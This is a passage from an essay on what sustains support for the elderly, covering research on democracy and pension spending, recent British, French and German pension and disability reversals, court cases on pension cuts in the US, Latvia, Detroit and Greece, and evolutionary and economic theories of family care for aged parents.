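If votes sustain pensions, countries without free elections should spend less on them. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2003) tested this in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, using data for 1960 to 1990. They compared countries of similar income, age structure, population, legal tradition and dependence on farming, and treated communist countries separately. Across 110 countries, complete democracies spent an estimated 0.08% of GDP less on pensions than complete autocracies, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Pension spending rose by 0.58% of GDP for each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over.

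They also looked at Spain, Portugal, Greece and Chile, which all changed regime in the period. Pension policy mostly continued as before. Spending grew more slowly under the Greek junta, and Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, raised employers' payroll tax rates by almost 40 percentage points in two years. A later version of the work, *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2010), again found only a weak link between democracy and pension budgets. *Social spending and democracy* (Gil and Mulligan, 2016) found that South American democracies spent the same or somewhat less on social programmes than similar non-democracies.

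Both democracies and non-democracies adopted public pensions early. Imperial Germany set up one of the first public schemes in the 1880s, and the Soviet Union had one by 1922. Britain and Sweden, which Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin count as democratic examples, started theirs in 1908 and 1913.

The study can't rule out a moderate effect of democracy, because its margin of error of 0.9 points of GDP is large when many of the countries spent little on pensions. Two countries can also spend the same amount on very different groups of people. A dictator might give generous pensions to retired soldiers and officials and nothing to farmworkers, and Mulligan and colleagues say that a full comparison of how governments divide the money was beyond their study. Differences between democracies also seem to matter. Peter Lindert found in 1994 that those with higher turnout had higher social spending, although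 his average democracy spent about as much as his average non-democracy. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues concluded in 2015 that democracy increases tax revenue, which suggests that the null result for pensions may not extend to government as a whole.

Dictators also need some popular support, and pensioners who can't vote them out may still have sons in the army. But the comparison does show that large public pensions don't require elections.

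### Pensions that create voters

Older Americans gained much of their political power after Social Security began. Campbell notes in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to be Active Citizens* that they were once the country's least politically active age group. The program started in 1935 with small payments to a fraction of retirees. By the 1970s it covered nearly everyone, and by the early 1980s older Americans had overtaken younger ones in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials.

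Campbell thinks the programme caused much of this change. A steady income and free time made it easier for retirees to take part in politics, and they paid attention because they now had benefits to lose. The pension also gave a diverse group of people a shared identity, which parties and lobby groups could appeal to. When the Reagan administration tried in 1981 to cut benefits for early retirees and delay increases for inflation, old people sent Congress a huge number of letters, and the government soon dropped the proposals.

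Older Americans' health and education, among other things, also changed over those decades, so the timing alone proves little. Differences by income are better evidence. Rich people usually participate more in politics than poor people, but when Social Security is at issue, retirees with low and middle incomes, who depend on it most, are more likely than wealthy ones to vote, donate and write to their representatives.

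If Campbell is right, votes help explain why American pensions survived, but not why they began. Old people were politically weak when taxpayers first gave them pensions, and the pensions then made them strong enough to defend the payments. A group that never receives such payments may therefore never become strong enough to demand them.

The effect of an older electorate on spending is harder to measure, because places with many old people differ in other ways too. James Poterba's 1997 study of American states found that education spending was lower where the population had aged, but this is a correlation. Researchers have come closer to showing cause and effect by studying young voters. Graziella Bertocchi and colleagues (2020) used the staggered introduction of state laws that let American teenagers register before they were old enough to vote. The laws increased young people's participation,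 and state governments then spent more on higher education. This suggests that budgets respond to who votes, but it doesn't show how much of any pension depends on pensioners' votes.

### Two British reversals

Britain recently tried to cut one benefit for the old and another for disabled people, and retreated on both within about a month.

In July 2024 the new Labour government announced that winter fuel payments, worth £200 or £300 a year to a pensioner household, would go only to pensioners on means-tested benefits. Around ten million people lost the payment. Charities and trade unions objected, and Labour's own conference voted for a reversal that September, but the government kept the cut through the winter. In May 2025 Labour did badly in local elections and lost the parliamentary seat of Runcorn and Helsby by six votes. Many Labour politicians blamed the fuel cut. Three weeks later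 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to reconsider it, and in June the government restored the payment to pensioners with incomes up to £35,000, about three-quarters of all pensioners.

The order of events suggests that votes mattered a lot. Other people's objections came first and achieved nothing, and the government changed course after it had lost elections. Some of the voters who punished Labour were probably not pensioners but younger people who thought the cut was mean, and the election results don't show how many voters were in each group.

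In March 2025 the UK government proposed to make it harder to qualify for Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of a disability whether or not the person works. More than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop the bill, enough to defeat the government. Ministers first offered to spare existing claimants. On 1 July, during the debate, they shelved the change for all claimants until the disability minister, Stephen Timms, had finished a review.

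Claimants owed the government's reversal on the cuts mainly to allies in parliament. These rebels' stated objections were that the cuts would push people into poverty and that ministers hadn't consulted disabled people. MPs with small majorities also had reason to worry about the votes of disabled people and their families, but a general election could be four years away. The government had just given way on the fuel payment, which may have encouraged the rebels.

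The one cut that survived roughly halves the health-related addition to Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, for most people who claim it from April 2026. Existing claimants keep the higher rate. A theory based on recipients' leverage would predict that the cut falls on future claimants, because people who will become ill in 2027 don't yet know it and so can't organise, write to their MPs or vote as a group.

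Parliament also kept the higher rate for new claimants who are close to death or have severe lifelong conditions. These people are among the least able to vote a government out, yet they did better than new claimants with milder conditions. Judgements about need are a more likely explanation for this than votes.

### Disputes in France and Germany

France passed a law in 2023 raising the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, despite months of strikes and protests. In October 2025 a new prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had no majority and needed the Socialists not to bring down his government, so he offered to suspend the increase until after the 2027 presidential election. Parliament approved the suspension in December. The first to benefit were workers in their early sixties, who could retire a few months sooner. People who had already retired gained nothing. This is close to Browning's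 account, in which the voters who matter most are those about to collect a pension.

In Germany, a group of 18 younger Christian Democrat MPs opposed the government's plan to hold the standard pension at 48% of average earnings until 2031. They threatened to vote against their own coalition because of what the plan would cost after 2031. The bill passed on 5 December 2025 with 318 votes, two more than an absolute majority of the chamber.

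### If pensioners lost the vote

In 1970 an American academic, Douglas Stewart, seriously proposed in *The New Republic* that everyone lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. He was annoyed by conservative retirees in California. Van Parijs uses the proposal as the starting point for a long discussion of how to stop ageing electorates from exploiting the young.

In the worked example, taking the vote away at 60 lowers the median voter's age from 50 to 40. If savings earn 2%, about 64% of the remaining voters are old enough to gain from the pension scheme, so it survives. If savings earn 4%, the break-even age rises to 41 and support falls to 47%, so the scheme narrowly loses. If pensioners could vote, it would win with 65% even at the 4% return.

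Current pensioners would be in more danger than the scheme itself. Two-thirds of the original electorate would gain from suspending pensions for a year. If pensioners were removed from the electorate, every remaining voter would gain from a suspension, as long as they expected the scheme to resume. Selfish workers might well keep the scheme for their own old age while taking whatever they could from current pensioners.

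Surveys suggest that actual workers are kinder than this. In a Belgian survey from 1982 that Van Parijs cites, 80% of people over 65 wanted higher pensions, but so did 61% of those under 25. In a survey of Americans of all ages in 2017, reported by Boskin and colleagues, only 18% felt certain that Social Security would be able to pay them benefits. Even so, just 15% wanted to slow the growth of benefits for current retirees, while 38% were willing to raise the payroll tax. People who doubt that they will get a pension have less of a selfish reason to protect anyone else's. (Answering a survey costs nothing, and some of these people have parents who would otherwise need their help.)

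Van Parijs concludes that disfranchising the old is "definitely a bad idea". The new majority could leave old people with less than justice requires, and constitutions change too slowly for anyone to correct the mistake quickly. He also concludes that no balance of power between selfish groups will reliably produce a just result, so decision-makers also need some sense of justice. But he doesn't think goodwill makes votes unnecessary. Before women could vote, husbands were supposed to look after their wives' interests, and Van Parijs has little doubt that women gained far more from their own votes than they lost when men stopped feeling responsible for them.

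Premise 2 is therefore false for most retirees in democracies. Their votes give them leverage, and they use it, as they did with British ministers in 2025. This objection is weaker for people with profound disabilities, who are few and often depend on others to vote with them in mind. Some of the support for both groups also seems to come from people who have nothing to fear from them.

Votes, unlike productive leverage, work only if other people honor them. If the only plumber on an island stops working, the pipes leak whatever anyone else thinks, but a vote has no effect until officials count it, the losers leave office, and the police and army obey the winners. Losing parties may accept defeat because they hope to win next time or fear unrest, in which case the arrangement is self-enforcing, or because they think they should. Either way, pensioners' votes protect them only while people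 with more physical and economic power accept the result. Whether human votes still counted once AI systems did the work would depend on the same acceptance.

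## Legal entitlement and what happens when the money runs short

A pension that depends on a majority vote can be ended by a later majority. A legal entitlement would protect pensioners better, because a court could make the government pay regardless of what the current majority wanted. Some pensioners have such a claim and others don't, even within one country. Those without one receive a pension only as long as each parliament leaves the policy in place.

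### Ephram Nestor's pension

Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913. He and his employers paid Social Security taxes from December 1936 to January 1955, and that November he qualified for a pension of $55.60 a month. In July 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party between 1933 and 1939, when membership was legal. Under a 1954 law, deportation on that ground also ended his pension.

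A lower court held that Congress had taken an accrued property right, meaning something Nestor already owned because of his years of work. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in Flemming v. Nestor (1960), by a vote of five to four according to the legal archive Oyez. Justice Harlan wrote for the majority that Social Security differs from a private annuity, where a contract fixes what the premiums buy. Workers pay a tax, and their benefits don't depend on how much tax they paid. Harlan argued that treating benefits as property would deprive the system of the "flexibility and boldness" it needed as conditions changed, and noted that the original Act had reserved Congress's right to amend or repeal any part of it.

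Under Harlan's opinion, the Constitution still protected pensioners, but only from cuts that were "patently arbitrary" and had no rational justification. This test is very easy to meet. The majority met it by reasoning that retirees support the American economy when they spend their pensions, which a retiree in Bulgaria would not do. It did not matter whether anyone in Congress had thought of this.

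Justice Black replied in dissent that people who pay for insurance expect to receive it. He accepted that Congress could close the scheme to newcomers and stop adding to what it owed existing members, but thought it had to pay what they had already earned. Justice Brennan noticed that the law took away pensions for only 14 of the 18 grounds for deportation. People deported because they had become a burden on public funds kept their pensions, though they would be spending them abroad too. Brennan concluded that Congress was punishing people it disapproved of without giving them a trial.

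In Brennan's comparison, Congress kept paying destitute deportees but cut off Communist ones, although the destitute had no more votes or allies in America. Blame explains this difference better than political leverage does.

American courts therefore give Social Security benefits only limited protection against cuts by Congress. Even so, Congress has cut them sparingly. When the pension fund nearly ran out of money in 1983, Congress delayed one inflation increase by six months and began taxing the benefits of better-off retirees. It also raised the full pension age from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the change affected nobody who was then over 45.

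### Why Roosevelt taxed wages

In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that funding Social Security from a tax on wages had been a mistake. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re* reprints Gulick's note of the conversation. Roosevelt conceded the economic argument but said the contributions were meant to give people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

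The legal right gave Nestor almost no protection, but the moral and political rights have lasted. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a think tank, reports that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats oppose benefit cuts, and that Americans regard the benefits as earned. An earmarked tax makes a cut look like taking back something people have bought. It also gives every worker a personal record of payments, so a politician who wants to repeal the programme has to face angry workers as well as retirees.

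This protection depends on voters' sense of fairness rather than on the courts. It also doesn't help people who have never contributed, since they have no record of payments to cite.

### Two courts that blocked cuts

Public employees in Illinois have the contractual right to benefits that the Supreme Court denied Nestor. The state's 1970 constitution makes membership of a public pension scheme an "enforceable contractual relationship" whose benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired". Delegates adopted the clause because the legislature had been underfunding pensions for decades, but the legislature continued to underfund them afterwards. The main state schemes held about 42% of the money they needed just before the clause was adopted and 41% in 2013.

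That year the legislature cut the pensions of existing members. It delayed retirement by up to five years for those under 46, capped the salary that counted towards a pension, and cancelled one to five of the annual 3% increases paid to retirees. Losing five increases leaves a pension permanently about 14% lower. The sponsors expected the package to reduce the schemes' unfunded debts by $21.4 billion.

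In 2015, all seven Illinois Supreme Court justices rejected the state's argument that a fiscal emergency allowed it to override the constitution's pension clause (*In re Pension Reform Litigation*). They replied that the clause has no exception for public safety, unlike other parts of the constitution. In 1970, a pension commission had proposed wording that would have let the legislature make reasonable changes, but no convention delegate would back it. The state had also largely caused its own emergency, and it let a temporary income tax increase lapse during the case.

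The justices then argued that letting an emergency cancel pensions would set a precedent. The legislature could later use an emergency to cancel the state's debts and eventually to seize private capital, and it could create the emergency itself through its funding decisions. "No rights or property would be safe from the State," they wrote. This argument gives people who might otherwise not care about retired teachers a reason to fear for their own property. Skeel (2015), in *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, was surprised by how far the ruling went, since it suggested that Illinois could never reduce these pensions, however bad its finances.

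The clause protects people only from the day they start a public job, so Illinois could lower pensions for future hires and had already done so for everyone who joined from 2011 onwards.

Latvia's judges were more flexible in a far worse crisis. GDP fell by more than 18% in the first half of 2009. In June parliament cut old-age pensions by 10%, or by 70% for pensioners with jobs, from July until the end of 2012, but spared disability pensions. Working pensioners got about two weeks' warning, although Latvian law required them to give their employers a month's notice if they wanted to resign to avoid the larger cut.

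The Constitutional Court of Latvia's *Case No. 2009-43-01* (2009) accepted that the state could temporarily cut pensions to balance the social insurance budget. But it found that parliament had acted too hastily to examine the alternatives properly, had taken the same 10% from the poorest pensioners as from the richest, and had made no plan to pay the money back. The government's promises to international lenders did not excuse this, and the judges found no evidence that the lenders had demanded these particular cuts. They also traced much of the deficit to a new benefit for parents, which the government had charged to the insurance budget without raising contributions. The benefit was due to cost about 83 million lats in 2009, and the pension cuts were meant to save 88 million.

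The Latvian court ordered the government to end the cuts by March 2010 and to repay pensioners in full by July 2015. Latvian pensioners therefore had a right to a careful decision about cuts and to eventual repayment, while Illinois pensioners had a right to full payment on time.

### Who enforces a debt against the state

A pensioner's legal right to a state pension protects her only if someone other than the state decides whether it has to pay, because the state owes her the money, makes the laws and employs the officials who would collect it. By contrast, a plumber whose customer won't pay can go to court, and officials will collect the money.

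The Illinois justices quoted a 1977 federal ruling that a government "can always find a use for extra money", so judges should be more suspicious than usual when a legislature says it must break its own financial promises.

Judges are also part of the state and can have their own interests. The Illinois legislature left the judges' pension scheme out of the 2013 cuts, although it was the second-worst funded of the five. This may have been meant to win the judges over, but they struck down the cuts anyway. However, the clause they upheld also protects their own pensions.

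Courts also have to rely on the losing side to obey. The Latvian ruling cast doubt on a €7.5 billion bailout, according to DW's *No pension cuts* (2009). The prime minister, Valdis Dombrovskis, complained that "we will just go bankrupt if we observe all legal norms", but Baltic Reports noted that he still promised to honour the judgment. Perhaps he thought the rules bound him, or perhaps he feared what voters and investors would do to a government that ignored its highest court. In the first case he was keeping a commitment, and in the second the pensioners had powerful allies. (Property rights that were supposed to bind AI systems would need the same kind of backing.)

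Detroit's bankruptcy shows how much pension protection depends on which court makes the final decision. Michigan's constitution protects earned public pensions in almost the same terms as Illinois's. But after Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, federal judge Steven Rhodes ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed him to cut pensions regardless of the state's constitution. American states can't file for bankruptcy, so Illinois couldn't use that law to cut its pensions.

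In the 2014 settlement, the city's ordinary retirees lost 4.5% of their monthly pension and all future increases for inflation. Retired police officers and firefighters, most of whom had no Social Security, kept their full pension and slightly less than half of the inflation increases. Both groups did far better than some of the city's financial creditors, who recovered less than a fifth of what the city owed them. People still working for the city moved to a less generous pension scheme for their remaining years of service.

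Much of the difference came from outside money. Charitable foundations, the state and supporters of the city's art museum promised $816 million over twenty years, on condition that it went to pensions and that the city didn't sell the art. Pensioners had to vote for the plan to get this money, and ordinary retirees faced a cut of up to 27% if they refused. Although the court was free to override the pension clause in the state's constitution, Rhodes also counted it as a reason pensioners could fairly receive more than other creditors. Retirees' health insurance had no such clause, and the city cut its obligation by about 90%.

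### Greece after 2010

Greek pensioners used to receive fourteen monthly payments a year. In 2010, under pressure from its lenders, the government abolished the last two. It gave pensioners over 60 a flat €800 a year instead, if their pension was no more than €2,500 a month. This cut the yearly income of someone on €600 a month by 5%, of someone on €1,500 by 10%, and of someone on €3,000 by 14%. More cuts followed, and in 2012 parliament abolished the €800 as well. It also took 5 to 20% from pensions above €1,000 a month, with the highest rates for the largest pensions.

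Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the pension cuts of 2010 as an emergency measure. In 2015 it struck down the cuts of 2012, for reasons much like the Latvian court's. By 2012 parliament had had time to study how the cuts would affect pensioners' lives, and it hadn't done so. But the ruling was mostly not retroactive, and the government passed a new pension law in 2016 rather than just restoring the old pensions. Pensioners later received about €1.4 billion in back payments, which covered only the eleven months between the ruling and the new law.

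The 2016 law treated current retirees better than future ones. It lowered the pension formula for everyone, but people who had already retired kept receiving the difference between their old pension and the new one as a "personal difference". Parliament planned to end this payment in 2019 but cancelled the plan shortly before it was due to start. In the first years of the crisis, by contrast, existing pensioners had taken large cuts.

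### Russia's unpaid pensions

In 1996, Russian officials left many pensions unpaid, in some cases for months, without formally cutting them. Pensioners kept their legal right to the money, but no court or ministry made the state pay, and inflation reduced the value of whatever arrived late.

In *The health implications of social security failure*, Jensen and Richter (2004) measured the harm with a survey that followed the same people before and after the crisis. Poverty doubled among pensioners who went unpaid. They ate fewer calories and less protein, used less medicine and saw doctors less often. They were 5 percent more likely to die in the following two years. Households worked more and sold possessions, but this replaced only a fifth of the lost pension.

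Richter (2004), in *Household welfare and income shocks The case of Russia*, used difference-in-differences to separate the effects of missing pensions from those of Russia's many other troubles. This method takes the change over time among unpaid pensioners and subtracts the change among paid ones, so anything that hurt both groups equally drops out. In this analysis, the decline in health and the rise in deaths occurred among elderly men. The method can still mislead if pensions went unpaid mainly in places where old people's health was already getting worse faster. The effects on food and poverty are easier to believe, since people who lose most of their income usually eat less.

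Kapstein and Milanovic argue in *Dividing the Spoils* that the government could have collected more money, but it bought the support of managers and workers with cheap state property and tax breaks, which left little for pensioners. In their model, pensions are funded by taxes on the whole economy, and privatised firms may pay a reduced rate. Suppose the normal rate is 20% and half the economy is private. If the government quietly lets private firms pay 10%, revenue falls from 20% of GDP to 15%, and the pension budget shrinks by a quarter. A government that cares only about re-election will do this as long as it gains more votes from the firms' managers and workers than it loses from pensioners.

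Kapstein and Milanovic estimate that pensioners made up about 40% of Russians of voting age. This looks too high, since they also put pensioners at 19% of the whole population. Even a much smaller bloc should have worried Boris Yeltsin, who faced an election in 1996. But old people in scattered rural districts had no organisation, while managers could pay for his campaign, and he won. Kapstein and Milanovic note that pensioners had similar voting strength across the former communist countries of Europe, yet gained relative to workers in Poland and lost badly in the Czech Republic. So a large group of voters may also need to be organised to protect its interests.

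Millions of pensioners were still without money in 1999 because the state was behind on pension payments. It generally paid pensions in full and on time only after a reform in 2002.

### Why current retirees are sometimes spared

Governments in these cases mostly trimmed pensions rather than abolishing them. Courts later reversed Latvia's cuts in full and Greece's in part. Nestor lost his whole pension, but he belonged to a small group that Congress despised. Russia came closest to repudiating pensions on a large scale, but it eventually resumed normal payment.

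Illinois, the United States in 1983 and Greece in 2016 put most of the long-term burden on people who hadn't yet retired. Purely selfish workers would do the reverse, suspending today's pensions and keeping their own. Governments may have spared the retired because they felt that people of 75 can't go back and save more, or equally because people who haven't been hired yet don't know they are losing anything. The same was true of the future claimants who bore Britain's recent disability cuts.

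Russia in 1996 is the clearest counterexample, because the people who went unpaid were already old. Latvia in 2009 and Greece in 2010 also hit current retirees first, probably because cutting a pension due in 2040 saves no cash this year. A government whose problem is long-term debt can announce cuts to future pensions and leave existing pensioners alone, but one that can't pay this month's bills has to cut payments it is making now. Retirees are therefore most exposed in a sudden crisis, when they have no time to adjust.

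The Latvian government still spared disability pensions during its sudden crisis. Disabled people were fewer than retirees and hadn't paid in more, so neither votes nor contributions explain this well. Parliament may have thought disabled people needed the money more.

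## Kinship and the care of aged parents

Parliaments and courts decide how much money old people receive, but relatives do most of the washing, cooking and driving. *Grandchild care and eldercare* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Schoenmaeckers, 2025) reports that most old people who need help get it only from their family, mainly wives and daughters. In the United States, AARP (an organisation for older people) and the National Alliance for Caregiving counted 63 million people in 2025 who had cared for an ill or disabled adult or child in the past year. That is nearly one adult in four, and about 45% more than in 2015.

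Aged parents need no leverage over children who support them out of love. But economists have proposed several reasons why a selfish child might also support a parent, and love for aged parents is harder to explain in evolutionary terms than one might expect.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. The condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, is

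rB > C.

C is the number of surviving offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper. It is one half between parent and child and between full siblings.

Suppose a mother makes an effort that costs her 0.5 future children but means that her daughter will eventually have 1.5 more. Then rB is 0.75, which is more than the cost of 0.5, so genes that incline mothers to make this effort will spread. Now suppose the daughter later makes the same effort for her 80-year-old mother. They are as closely related as before, but the mother will have no more children. If she also can't help other relatives have more, B is zero and the rule isn't satisfied, however small the cost.

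The rule concerns which feelings are likely to evolve, and people don't do the calculation themselves. It explains parents' love for their children much better than it explains children's care for frail parents.

### Useful grandmothers

Supporting an old woman can still bring a reproductive benefit if she helps her relatives raise children. According to the grandmother hypothesis, women evolved to live for decades after menopause because of this help. Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues developed the idea while studying the Hadza hunter-gatherers of Tanzania, whose older women dig up large amounts of edible roots. When a mother was busy with a newborn, her older children's growth depended on how much food their grandmother gathered. In 2004, Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues analyzed Finnish and Canadian records from the 18th and 19th centuries and found that women had about two extra grandchildren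 for every decade they lived past 50.

Suppose that a couple raise 0.3 fewer surviving children because they feed a grandmother, but 0.5 more because she helps them. They gain 0.2 children overall, so they don't need to be altruistic to feed her. If she spent all her time helping the wife's sister's children instead, the 0.5 extra nieces and nephews would be genetically equivalent to only 0.25 of the wife's own children, which is less than the 0.3 the couple lost.

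This explains why families might support grandmothers who are still useful, but those grandmothers can offer help in return. Simon Chapman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the benefit ends as grandmothers age. In Finnish families before industrialisation, young children were more likely to survive if their mother's mother was alive and aged between 50 and 75. They were less likely to survive if they lived with a father's mother over 75, especially if she was close to death. If families supported grandmothers only because they were useful, they would stop at about the age when most grandmothers start to need care.

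In modern Europe, adult children seem to help their aged parents according to need rather than in return for past childcare. Lefebvre and colleagues studied old people who had difficulty with at least one basic task, such as dressing or bathing. Only 18% of those over 80 had been minding a given child's children about a decade earlier, compared with 51% of those under 70. Yet that child helped 29% of the over-80s and only 11% of the under-70s. The over-80s probably needed more help because they were frailer and more often widowed.

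### Attachment that outlives its function

This care can also be reconciled with Hamilton's rule if it grows out of childhood attachment. A small child who is strongly attached to its parents is more likely to survive, so selection favours the attachment. It may then last for life because selection against it was weak. A mechanism that made people indifferent to their parents at the right moment would be complicated, and it could reduce a child's chance of survival if it started working too early.

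If this is right, people should also love relatives who can't help them pass on their genes. A profoundly disabled child who will never have children is a good test, because B is zero there too, and many parents care for such a child for decades. People also look after adoptive parents, who aren't their genetic relatives.

Dementia is another useful case, because someone with advanced dementia can't return a favor and usually can't change a will. *Caring for dependent parents* (Klimaviciute, Perelman and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2004 study in which most carers of people with dementia described the experience as positive and satisfying, though those who found it unbearable may have stopped before they could be asked. Other studies it cites found more depression and distress among people who had taken on over 20 hours of care a week, so carers who act out of love may still suffer.

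The attachment account's weakness is that it fits almost any case of care after the fact. It also can't be a complete explanation, since people in some societies have killed or abandoned frail parents in times of hunger, though presumably they were attached to them too.

### Inheritance as payment

Many old parents own wealth their children hope to inherit. *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1985) proposed that parents keep wealth in a form they can bequeath and make each child's share depend on how the child behaves.

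Suppose a widow has $200,000 and two sons, and each son would need $60,000 to make up for the trouble of visiting her regularly for the rest of her life. She tells them that only sons who visit will inherit. If both visit, each inherits $100,000 and is $40,000 better off than if he had stayed away. The threat is less believable if she has only one son, because he may doubt that she would leave everything to charity.

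Bernheim and colleagues found that adult children visited and phoned their parents more when the parents had more wealth to bequeath, and concluded that bequests are often a payment for services. If so, these children expect something back, contrary to premise 3, and their parents have leverage because they own the wealth, contrary to premise 2.

But parents rarely use this leverage openly. McGarry (1999) found in two American surveys that equal bequests were common. While they were alive, parents gave more to their worse-off children, which looks like concern for need. Equal bequests don't quite refute the theory, because the two sons in the example also inherit equal amounts if the threat works on both. They are harder to explain when one daughter does nearly all the caring.

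### Setting an example

Donald Cox and Oded Stark suggested that people look after their parents partly because their own children are watching and may copy them. Economists call this the demonstration effect. If helping a parent lowers a person's well-being by 3 units and receiving similar help in old age would raise it by 10, a selfish person should help if doing so raises the chance of receiving that help by at least 30 percentage points.

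There is evidence that families copy their elders. A review by Anne Laferrère and François-Charles Wolff, cited by Klimaviciute and colleagues, found that people were more likely to help parents who had cared for their own parents. *Bequests, Inheritances and Family Traditions* (2005) found that Americans who had received an inheritance expected to leave larger bequests, even after allowing for many other differences. These findings don't show that people help in order to be copied, which is also part of the theory. Children could just as well pick up the habit from parents who never thought about setting an example.

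If people help their parents out of self-interest, to set an example for their own children, those with more children should have more to gain from helping. In the data used by Lefebvre and colleagues, people with three or more children helped their parents less often (18%) than people with one (24%). Larger families also leave people with less time, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. People without children would provide a better test because they have no children to set an example for, but this sample excluded them.

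### Family rules and cultivated tastes

In *The Political Economy of Intergenerational Cooperation*, Cigno (2005) describes a version of the pension game played within a single family. Each adult must pay a set amount to each of her children and to her parent, but owes nothing to a parent who broke the rules. The simpler rule of paying the old if they paid when young fails because it lacks this exception. Under Cigno's rule, a woman who refuses to pay such a parent has done nothing wrong, and her children can tell her refusal from ordinary selfishness because they know their family's history.

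As in the larger game, a middle-aged woman pays her mother because her own children would otherwise owe her nothing.

Suppose a middle-aged woman earns 55 units, pays her mother 10 and spends 5 on each of three children, who will each pay her 10 when she is old. She then has 30 for herself in middle age and 30 in old age. If she paid her mother nothing, had no children and saved without earning interest, she could have only 27.5 in each period. But if savings grow by half before she retires, she can keep 30, save the other 25 and have 37.5 in old age. A selfish woman would then leave the family arrangement.

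On this theory, good savings accounts and public pensions should end families' financial support for the old. Cigno thinks that rules about attention could survive, because no public authority can easily force people to pay attention to their relatives. Cigno deliberately assumed that people are selfish, reasoning that rules that hold among selfish people will hold even more strongly among people who love each other. Still, selfish people in the model have children only to be supported in old age. Many people with good pensions have children anyway, so something other than the return on investment must motivate them.

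Baker and Jacobsen suggest that parents can save for old age by creating a demand for what old people have to offer. In their model, middle-aged parents put effort into giving their children a taste for a cultural good, such as stories, songs or rituals. Years later the children pay them for supplying it, and the stronger the taste, the more they pay.

Food taboos can secure support for the old without any payment. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari considered ostrich eggs too dangerous for anyone but elders to eat, and the Chukchi of Siberia believed that reindeer milk harmed the young. Leo Simmons, whose 1945 survey Baker and Jacobsen use, couldn't prove that old people invented such taboos, but observers often saw elders bending the rules to their own advantage.

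In Baker and Jacobsen's model, old people have something to trade because their children want what they supply. The model may explain a good deal about societies in which elders run the rituals, but it can't explain why anyone would feed an old man who no longer remembers how to perform them.

### Love or exchange in European families

Two teams of economists reached different conclusions from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over. In *Is It True Love?*, Alessie, Angelini and Pasini (2014) examined the money that parents gave their children and the time that children gave their parents. In both cases they rejected pure altruism as the motive in favour of exchange. But they used separate samples for money and time, so they didn't observe both transfers within the same parent-child relationship.

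Klimaviciute and colleagues linked the help adult children give their parents with the money they receive from them. They studied 28,780 adult children in 13 countries who lived apart from their parents and had at least one parent over 65. In the year before the 2007 interviews, 11% had helped a parent with personal care, housework or paperwork, and 12% had received more than €250 from a parent.

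If parents pay their children for care, the amount of care and the amount of money should rise or fall together as parents' wealth increases. If a family norm sets the amount of care, it does not depend on the parents' wealth. If children provide care out of concern for their parents, they will do less when the parents can afford to hire someone.

| | Care that richer parents receive | Money that richer parents give |
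|---|---|---|
| Exchange | more or less | changes in the same direction as care |
| Family norm | the same | the same or more |
| Moderate altruism, if paid care can replace family care | less | more or less |
| Found in northern, central and southern Europe | less | more |
| Found in eastern Europe | the same | the same |

The exchange explanation therefore failed in three of the four regions. It could still fit the wealth figures in eastern Europe, but if it were right, better-educated children there would have helped less because their time is worth more, and they didn't. Klimaviciute and colleagues concluded that children in eastern Europe follow a family norm, and that children elsewhere are moderately altruistic, meaning that they care about their parents' wellbeing, but less than their own.

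The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Alessie and colleagues rejected *pure* altruism, and Klimaviciute and colleagues also found that perfect altruism on both sides didn't fit. Moderate altruism is easy to confirm because it allows so many patterns, and Klimaviciute and colleagues accept that they haven't shown it is the true explanation. When they looked only at parents without a partner, who depend most on their children, wealth no longer affected how much help the parents received. Still, the data don't support the idea that children mainly help the parents who have the most to leave them.

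A single year of data can also miss an exchange that takes decades. Lefebvre and colleagues therefore followed 2,760 pairs over time, each made up of an old person and an adult child who had children of their own. If the old person had looked after those grandchildren in the mid-2000s, the adult child was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be helping them about a decade later. On average, 22% of the adult children were helping by then. Almost daily childcare raised the chance by 9 or 10 points, while occasional childcare made no clear difference. The effect was clear for daughters but not for sons. Lefebvre and colleagues say it comes from southern and eastern Europe, although only the eastern estimate reached even weak statistical significance.

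Lefebvre and colleagues describe the help that adult children give to parents who minded the grandchildren as a quid pro quo. A grandmother can't take back her babysitting by the time she needs help, so a selfish daughter would accept the childcare and later do nothing. Their model avoids this problem by assuming that the daughter decides in advance how much care she will give and sticks to it. If the result does reflect an exchange, it therefore also reflects people keeping a commitment to a past contributor after the contributions have stopped. Close families may also do more of both kinds of care. Repayment explains only a small part of the help, since roughly a fifth of adult children helped even when their parents hadn't minded the grandchildren.

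### Whether public pensions displace family support

Suppose a woman gives her father $100 a month purely because he needs it. If the government taxes her $100 a month to raise his pension by the same amount, she can stop giving and both will have as much money as before. If family support were purely altruistic, public pensions would therefore replace it dollar for dollar.

In the family experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *An experimental study on the crowding-out effect of public transfers* (Güth, Offerman and colleagues, 2000), 110 students played a game in which they had an income of 20 units when young. Average support for the old was 1.53 units when the pension tax was 5% of income and 1.01 units when it was 25%. This drop of a third is large, but with only 11 independent groups it could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

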